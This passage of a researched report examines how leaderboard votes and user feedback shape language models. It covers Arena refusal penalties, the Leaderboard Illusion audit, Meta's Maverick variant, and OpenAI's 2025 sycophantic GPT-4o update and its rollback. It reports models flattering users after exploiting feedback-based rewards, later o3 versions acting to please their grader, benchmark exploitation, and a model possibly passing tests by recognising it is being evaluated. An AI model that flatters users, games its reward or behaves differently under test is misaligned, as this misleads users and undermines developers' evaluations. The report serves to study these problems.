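| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

The technical refusals also matter for honesty. A model that truthfully says it can't look up the gold price wins 13% of votes against a model that answers normally. Some of those rivals may have had the information and others may have made it up, and the votes don't show which. But a developer who trained on these votes without checking the facts would teach its model that admitting a limit usually loses.

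Some of the penalty for ethical refusals is deserved. OpenAI's tool for detecting harmful content flagged only 30% of the messages that models refused on ethical grounds. Many of the others were harmless or borderline, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of votes when the tool had flagged the message and 7% when it hadn't. Even for requests about illegal activity, refusals won only 15% of votes, though about half of the votes on those requests were ties.

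Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer, by 9 percentage points per standard deviation of length, perhaps because the longer ones gave reasons or offered an alternative. In a separate user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. Their judgement of whether an answer was ethically appropriate depended far more on how the model responded than on the user's intent.

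Arena voters' dislike of refusals gives labs only a modest incentive to train models to refuse less, because refusals are rare. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score 23 percentage points lower than ordinary answers, but they made up only 2.7% of all answers. If a model that refused at this rate stopped refusing and its new answers did as well as ordinary ones, its win rate would rise by about 0.6 percentage points, worth roughly 4 rating points. A model that refused 10% of requests would gain about 16 rating points. Either gain could move a model up several places in a tight ranking, but neither would make a weak model a leader.

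Losing a vote is also different from losing a customer. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs of real conversations to test whether people continue after a refusal. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing these conversations gives an estimate of the refusal's effect, provided they don't differ in other ways.

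Kireyev got precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and in the other six he found no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, while the estimate for GPT-4.1 mini was close to zero. These estimates measure only whether the conversation continued, so they count a user who retries the refused request as staying and don't capture a subscription cancelled the following week.

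Refusals may still affect who gets some of the business. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modeled user choice from Arena votes and found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky requests. Making every developer follow the same refusal policy could therefore concentrate the market further. Proprietary developers with strict policies lose some demand to rivals, which gives them a commercial reason to refuse less. But Arena's visitors pay nothing, and the businesses that provide most of the revenue may have little interest in risky requests.

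### When a model replaces the voter

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and their verdicts can differ from those of human voters. When GPT-4o judged the same Arena comparisons, ethical refusals won 31% of the time, nearly four times their win rate among human voters. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, they won 27% of the time. Both models penalised technical refusals more than ethical ones, the reverse of the human pattern. So a company that switched from human votes to a model judge could end up with a model that refuses more, even if the market hadn't changed. The switch wouldn't necessarily make the model admit its limits more often, because GPT-4o penalised technical refusals about as much as people did.

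A model judge can also reward agreement without anyone asking it to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 20 values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. They never mentioned sycophancy in their instructions, but the rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, each on rubrics that emphasised either one of these values or its opposite.

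The copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for one trained on a neutral rubric. The copy trained to show the value had the higher rate in all 20 pairs, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points. The average gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3 after 1,000, when the experiment ended, so a longer run might well have widened it. However, the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. A developer who wants a supportive assistant could probably avoid much of the problem by reading the rubric before training on it.

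## How developers have used public leaderboards

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025), an audit of Arena, provides the most complete evidence on whether developers choose and train models to please voters.

The audit covers 243 models from 42 developers and draws on about 2 million battles, Arena's word for a pair of answers put to a vote. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a model developer that competes with the companies the audit criticises. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing voters a Cohere model less often than proprietary ones.

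### Private tests before release

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and used the models' answers about who made them to identify the developers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images, for a total of 43. They found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, but Arena didn't dispute them in its detailed reply to the audit.

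The lead also changed hands quickly in November 2024. An experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on the 14th, a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another Gemini took it back on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that nobody develops a new model in a week, so Google was probably testing several at once. A company with a finished variant could release it the day after a rival took the lead, but the dates alone don't show that Google did this.

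### Luck and real popularity

Testing many variants raises the winner's published rating even if all of them are equally good. Every rating contains some error because it depends on a limited number of votes, so a developer that keeps only the highest rating is partly picking the luckiest variant. The expected inflation is

inflation = standard error × m

The standard error is the typical size of the error in one rating. The number m is the expected highest value among that many random draws from a standard bell curve.

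| Variants tested | m | Inflation if the standard error is 10 points | Inflation if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and each had a standard error of 10 points, the top scorer would have been rated about 20 points too high. Under Arena's rating formula, a standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes between evenly matched models, or fewer if many are ties. Collecting four times as many votes would halve the overestimate.

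This kind of inflation raises a model's leaderboard score without changing the model or how the developer post-trains it.

The result is different if voters really do prefer some variants. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points and the standard error is still 10. The top-scoring variant of 27 will then look about 45 points better than the average variant, and about 36 of those points will be real. If the developer releases that variant, customers get a model that better suits voters' tastes. If the variants came from training runs that rewarded different tones or lengths, the developer has also used the votes to help choose how it trains.

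New votes can distinguish a lucky rating from one gained by tuning a model to voters' tastes. New voters won't repeat the chance errors that raised a lucky rating, so it falls. But they probably share the earlier voters' tastes, so a model tuned to those tastes keeps its lead.

Singh and colleagues tested this with their own models. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, that gap must be due to chance. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Judging by the published margins of error, this second gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so it probably partly reflects a real difference between the variants. But the researchers describe these scores as "the extreme ends" of those obtained, so chance could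 explain more of the gap than the standard error suggests.

### Training on Arena's data

Arena's prompts and votes are also useful for training, and some developers received far more of them than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

Some companies got more data from Arena than others, partly because Arena showed their models more often. At the peak, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Private variants also bring in data. When Cohere had three variants on the site instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt sent to it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20%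 of the data.

Old prompts help only a little in predicting the exact wording of new ones. In the audit's sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Old prompts may be a better guide to the topics visitors ask about. One released set of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

To estimate how useful this data is, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. They then used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users.

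| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, even though the researchers did not try to find the best training settings. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where both copies trained on Arena data scored slightly lower than the one trained without it. This isn't good evidence that Arena data damages knowledge, because the copy with the most Arena data lost less than the copy with 30%.

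MMLU is a narrow check, however. Training on conversational prompts may not teach a model many new facts, but it could still make the model more helpful in ways that MMLU doesn't measure. A test on conversations from outside Arena would have been fairer. The experiment shows that a developer can train for Arena-like tests, but it didn't measure calibration, sycophancy or refusals, so it doesn't show how that training affects honesty.

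### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model entered Arena in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Voters had rated a different version from the one Meta released. *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the launch announcement, which attributed Maverick's rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". Willison admits he missed this wording at first.

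Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The 30-place drop may exaggerate the difference in quality. The Decoder notes that many models' scores were very close, and that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, all of which tend to win votes. When Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the model fell only from second to fifth. This suggests that voters also liked something the adjustment doesn't capture, such as the model's tone.

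In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied a separate accusation, that it had trained on test questions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said that users were noticing uneven quality because some services were still setting up the model.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen the training himself. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and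 sidelined the whole generative AI group. If so, the consequences of getting caught were severe, which gives other developers a reason not to try the same thing.

The Maverick episode is good evidence that a large developer post-trained a model to please voters, but much weaker evidence that competition changed the models people use, because Meta released a different version. It is unclear why Meta kept two versions. It may have thought the chattier one would suit voters but not people building products, in which case demand from those people was countering the leaderboard's influence.

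### Arena's reply to the audit

Arena answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could test as many variants as it liked, subject to Arena's capacity, and that large labs tested more because they developed more. By its count, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This is a good answer to the charge, but equal rules still favour companies that can afford to make dozens of variants, and smaller labs may not have known that they could test as many.

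Arena also denied that the policy was secret, since it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to say explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests the published rules had left this unclear.

The sharpest disagreement was over how much private testing raises a score. In the audit's original simulation, the gain was about 100 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had assumed, and that this width determined the result. Arena also objected that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and argued that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

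Arena ran its own simulation from real votes and found that luck added only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This fits the table above, because 3,000 votes give a standard error of 5 or 6 points. A revised version of the audit describes a new simulation in which testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, although one summary in that version still gives 100 points for 10 variants. Luck alone would add 50 points only if the standard error were about 27, so real differences between the simulated variants probably account for much of that gain.

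Arena is therefore right that luck has a small effect once a model has thousands of votes, and that fresh votes after release shrink the effect towards zero. For example, pooling 3,000 fresh votes with 3,000 from testing halves the inflation. But a launch probably gets most of its publicity before many fresh votes arrive, and even 11 points can move a model up several places.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies of Aya-Vision overlapped, and that the gap between their scores was therefore ordinary noise. The researchers would have expected noise from identical copies, but they were concerned that a developer could hide the lower score and publish the higher one.

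Arena also pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, so doubling the win rate there doesn't mean doubling it with real voters. Singh and colleagues had defended using ArenaHard by noting that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test that ranks existing models correctly can still overstate the progress of a model trained on very similar prompts.

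The dispute about open models is mostly about definitions. Arena said that they made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, while the audit's figure appeared to be 8.8%. That lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the audit's figure for open-weight models brings the total to nearly 39%. Arena said that some companies' models appeared so often because it shows the best models more frequently to give visitors a better experience.

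Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought Arena's first responses on social media missed the main problem, which was that developers could withdraw unsuccessful variants without revealing their scores. He wanted each top-ranked model to have a note saying how many variants its developer had tested and how the others scored.

### What Arena has changed

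Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score for an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. This rule addresses the Maverick case, in which the tested and released models differed.

Arena now also labels a model's score preliminary if its developer tested it anonymously, until enough fresh votes arrive. The original plan required 2,000 fresh votes and applied only to developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule applies to all developers but doesn't specify how many votes are needed. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired, a step it took after the audit found that 205 of 243 models had almost disappeared from battles, most without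 notice.

The leaderboard's operator has not adopted the audit's most direct remedies, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit how many a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want.

An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A developer could use one to make its model chattier for voters without extra training. The current policy omits the sentence allowing this, though the practice may continue.

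According to both versions, Arena shares conversation data from private tests with developers "to help them improve their models". In an older document, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena offered samples of up to 20% of the votes. Private testing can therefore give developers training material as well as a score.

Developers can also manipulate rankings without any training. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used public leaderboard data to show that a developer could raise a model's rank by casting strategic votes, choosing prompts that favour it, or entering irrelevant extra models. They did not show that any company has done this. A developer that did would have less need to tune its model to voters' tastes.

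### Arena's paid testing service

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a year) rose from $30 million in December to $100 million in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

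According to the research company Sacra, customers pay based on how many battles, votes and prompts their tests use. Customers can test a model before release, while they can still change it.

The revenue suggests that developers take voters' preferences seriously, since few companies would keep paying for results they ignored. It doesn't show how they use those results. A lab might use them to choose between candidate models, to decide what to train on next, or only to check that a new version hasn't become worse at German. The revenue also includes payments from businesses that only want help choosing a model to buy.

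Arena's customers include labs whose models it ranks in public. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, Sacra counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 publicly ranked models, and warns that even the appearance of bias could damage trust in the ranking. When LMArena announced the service in *New Product*, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method, with no preferential treatment. There is no evidence here that anyone has bought a higher rank, and Arena would risk its whole business by selling one.

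Arena has a less obvious conflict of interest over its rules on private testing. It earns more when paying labs test more variants, so a strict cap could cost it money. A requirement to publish every score might also put customers off. The paid service gives Arena a reason to keep allowing unlimited variants, but it can't explain why Arena first allowed them, because Arena did so before the service existed.

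There is less evidence from 2026 that developers tuned models to particular benchmarks. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that labs found this year that their models could score highly by exploiting a benchmark's rules, without having the ability it was meant to measure, but it gives no examples. It also quotes Arena's funding announcement, in which Arena argues that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested. Arena sells an alternative to fixed benchmarks, so it benefits if people believe this.

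Even if the report is accurate, the models may have learned to exploit tests during training without developers intending it or noticing until afterwards. Later versions of o3 similarly came to act according to what their grader seemed likely to reward. Arena's new Alignment Index, which checks for failings such as false claims to have finished a task, could in principle reward developers for fixing this behavior.

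### From rankings to training targets

LMArena openly tells visitors that companies use it to test many variations of unreleased models and find the best one, and that users' feedback can influence "which models move forward". Companies do not publish how much weight they give this feedback compared with their own tests of coding or safety.

Whether companies train on Arena's data is also not public. Singh and colleagues think it is likely because so much depends on a high rank. They note that a company could also benefit without training on the conversations directly, for example by using them to decide how much of each kind of training data to include. Their conclusion is plausible, but they base it on companies' incentives rather than on any company's records.

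The private variants could help settle whether making a model more popular with voters makes it less honest. A company that has tested 27 of them knows how popular each one was, and it could test them all for calibration, sycophancy and refusals. If the most popular variants did worst on those tests, that would show a trade-off among the company's candidates, and its choice of which to release would show how it handled that trade-off. Outsiders can't run this comparison, because Arena keeps the private ratings confidential and only the developers have the models.

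## User feedback in ChatGPT's training, 2025 to 2026

AI companies seldom explain how they use customer feedback in training. OpenAI did so in 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Journalists later interviewed dozens of OpenAI staff. OpenAI's explanation and these interviews make the update the best-documented case of a commercial signal changing a model's behavior.

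### The new reward

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company prepares such updates. Staff test many small changes to post-training separately, then combine them into one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

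In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and the update's other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

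Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but an example with invented numbers shows how the combination could still do harm. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Now suppose a second change also favours flattery, though not enough to put the flattering answer ahead by itself, and the two changes together reduce the primary signal's share to 60%. The flattering answer then wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes answers like it more common.

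OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memories of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it. He is more suspicious of the thumbs-up than the thumbs-down, because people click thumbs-down when an answer frustrates them, but it is less clear who regularly clicks thumbs-up, or why.

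### Why the tests didn't stop it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*. They report that engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which the company gives small groups of users different versions and compares their reactions. Staff came to call the winning version HH.

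These were the main checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
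| Expert testing | Staff's own impressions after long use | Some felt it was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI had tests for hallucination (stating invented things as fact) and deception, but used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

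The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because, like the new reward, it measured users' approval. If training has taught a model to win approval by flattering people, a test that counts approval will record an improvement. Users' approval therefore influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to choose HH over the other candidates. Choosing by approval could have favoured a flattering version even if approval had not been rewarded in training.

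Human testers came closest to catching HH's sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI described a vaguer warning. It said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Either way, managers had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test scores, and they released HH because users had liked it. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

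### The rollback

HH reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. Users began complaining immediately and posted the most absurd replies. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt rather than training. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) describes a hacker's claim to have extracted the prompt from before and after the change. The first version included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the second included one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also quotes a model designer at OpenAI as saying that the original system message had unintended effects.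 OpenAI has not published figures that separate the prompt's effect from that of training.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might not have prevented the problem, since people who tried HH were more likely to come back to it. Asking people months later whether the advice had been good would be a better measure, but OpenAI was updating the model every couple of months.

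In its second explanation, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

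If that account is right, OpenAI knowingly accepted some sycophancy to keep skills that customers could see. This is closer to the suspected trade-off than the release of HH, when managers apparently didn't realise how bad the problem was. But OpenAI was choosing between finished models, and GG's skills may not have depended on its flattery. More training might have kept the skills and removed the flattery, as OpenAI later tried to do with GPT-5.

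### Training on head-to-head choices

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on direct comparisons, using a method its staff called LUPO. People involved in the training described it in a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted. ChatGPT showed users slightly different answers to their own questions, and OpenAI used millions of their choices to train updates.

These comparisons resemble Arena's votes, but OpenAI controls the data, so it doesn't need to share it with competitors, and the person choosing is usually in the middle of a real task or a personal conversation. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman's warning that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Arena's voters, who also judge answers to their own messages, tended to prefer answers that agreed with them. A paid rater might be more impartial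 but would know less about what the user needed.

The method seems to have been good for business. People involved told the *Journal* that colleagues credited GPT-4o with helping produce big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. This is weaker evidence than an A/B test, since ChatGPT gained many other features in those years. But it helps explain why the company would want to keep using such data after the April failure.

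Business customers have much less influence on this kind of training than people with personal accounts. OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train on what business users type or receive, including through its API. A software company that wants blunt criticism of its code can complain or cancel, but its engineers' reactions don't enter training unless the company opts in. The feedback therefore comes mostly from people using ChatGPT on personal accounts, who may value friendliness more.

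### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports that the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6% on OpenAI's own tests. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% for free users and 75% for subscribers. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

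Some users hated it when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* describes people on Reddit comparing the change to losing a close friend, and others complaining that GPT-5's answers were shorter and less helpful. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company would not remove it again without notice.

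The protest is evidence of demand for GPT-4o, but not all of that demand was for flattery. Users could legitimately complain about shorter answers, and those who had built habits around one model had reason to resent losing it overnight. Altman made a similar distinction in October, when questions about GPT-4o overwhelmed a public Q&A session. He said some users loved the model and that it had caused others harm "that they really didn't want".

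### "Code orange" and "code red"

That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The Information later reported that ChatGPT had grown less since GPT-5 than OpenAI hoped, although its weekly users had reached a record 910 million.

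OpenAI already had a reason to be careful with this goal. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with MIT researchers, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, because people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more. Still, a rise in daily use doesn't prove that users are better off. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to ChatGPT when they find it useful, which is surely true of many of them.

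Google released Gemini 3 in November, and its strong benchmark results put more pressure on OpenAI. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman wanted to move resources to ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. The memo isn't public, but Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, confirmed the alert on stage a week later. According to Fortune (2025), he said the alert would help the company focus and speed up improvements to its models.

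*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the *Journal*, reports that Altman used the memo to ask staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The article explains that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professional evaluations of the answers, and that relying on them had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman reportedly thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the increase in daily use.

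Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, also quotes Altman as writing that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", a public ranking of models. Tangermann infers that OpenAI was willing to make its models more sycophantic, but the quote doesn't establish that. A company can also use users' clicks to find answers that are wrong, slow or needlessly preachy. The memo shows that Altman responded to a competitor by asking OpenAI to use customers' reactions more. The effect on honesty depends on how OpenAI used those reactions and what it did to correct for flattery.

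### GPT-4o's retirement and the lawsuits

In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It publicly cited falling use, with only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still talking to the model each day, though that could be hundreds of thousands of people. According to people who spoke to the *Journal*, officials also said in internal meetings that they had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision.

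A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety, which no court has yet established. They also credit the lawsuits with pushing OpenAI to retire the model, a claim they have an obvious interest in making. Still, OpenAI very likely considered the lawsuits when deciding whether to keep a little-used model.

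### What OpenAI has said in 2026

OpenAI still uses feedback to shape its models' personalities. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considered users' preference for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users of these models can choose a base style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This avoids imposing one personality on everybody, but the people who turn the warmth up may be those most easily harmed by flattery. Because warmth training reduced accuracy in some experiments, OpenAI should probably test each setting separately.

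OpenAI has revealed less about how it uses clicks and comparisons. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information that users "provide or generate" among its sources. That phrase could cover conversations, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and head-to-head choices, and it doesn't show how much weight any of them has in the reward. Altman had instructed the company to make better use of user signals, but a reader can't tell whether it did so by changing the reward, by choosing between candidates differently, or only by finding faults to fix.

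OpenAI has become more cautious about what its tests can establish. In September it revised the GPT-6 Astra System Card, its safety report on that model, to say that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The report also discusses cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded. The same caution applies to the sycophancy tests OpenAI promised in 2025, since a reward-seeking model could pass them by recognising that it is being tested.

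### Competition or a mistake?

Lambert rejects the theory that OpenAI made GPT-4o flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because people noticed. He attributes the flattery to a simple error in training and evaluation. People who train models' behaviour at several labs told him that keeping users was far from their main concern, and that they focused more on problems such as making models suitably permissive on sensitive topics.

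OpenAI's conduct mostly supports him. Its Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and a company that wanted the flattery would have had little reason to withdraw it in three days and publish a detailed account of its failures. But the people who train a model don't always decide whether to release it. Turley's team watched how often users came back, one of the measures on which HH did best. Even if the trainers weren't thinking about retention, it could have affected which version they were allowed to release.

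A mistake can also have commercial causes. OpenAI had several ways to tell whether users liked a model but no formal test for whether it was flattering them. A version that was too blunt would probably have failed the A/B test, while one that was too flattering could pass. Errors would therefore tend to be toward flattery, even if nobody wanted a sycophantic model.

Competition in particular is harder to blame. OpenAI hired a company to measure ChatGPT's audience in early 2023, when the product was a few months old and had few strong rivals. Even without rivals, OpenAI would have needed growth to justify its valuation to investors. No published record of the April decision mentions a competitor.

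The evidence from late 2025 is stronger on this point, because Turley and Altman both referred to competition when they asked staff to make ChatGPT more popular. However, both messages came after OpenAI had released GPT-5, a less sycophantic model, in an already crowded market. OpenAI also planned to release its next model the week after the code red memo, which left almost no time to retrain it. Any effect of the memo would have to appear in later models, and OpenAI has not published comparable sycophancy figures for models from before and after the memo.

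The rollback shows that flattery can hurt a developer. HH's flattery embarrassed OpenAI within a weekend, although no one has shown that the company lost many customers. This pressure worked because HH was ridiculous enough for users to mock it on social media. The milder GG got much less attention, and GPT-4o stayed the default until August. By then OpenAI faced reports of delusions and court cases, while many of the model's most loyal users were pushing the company to keep it.

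## What release announcements and system cards emphasise

OpenAI has published little about how it now uses customers' clicks in training, but both it and its rival Anthropic describe at length what they think is good about each new model. Launch announcements are advertisements, so they show which qualities a developer expects will sell the model, but not how it divided its training effort. A company may leave out something it worked hard on, and some of the improvements it advertises may be unplanned.

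Both companies also publish system cards, long technical reports on the tests they ran before release. Far fewer customers are likely to read these. If a result appears in the system card but not in the marketing, the developer may have thought it wouldn't help sales, though some results are too technical for an advertisement.

### What the announcements advertise

These are some of the claims the two companies made for launches in the second half of 2026, in their announcements and product pages:

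| Model | Capability | Price or speed | Honesty, accuracy or alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Three times the next-best score on ARC-AGI 3 | Half the price of Fable 5 | Lowest rates of deceptive behaviour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Cut a web app's load times in 39 of 40 attempts | 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5 | Best scores yet on Anthropic's behavioural audit |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 10.3% | Up to 30% cheaper per task | Matches or beats Sonnet 5 on most alignment measures |
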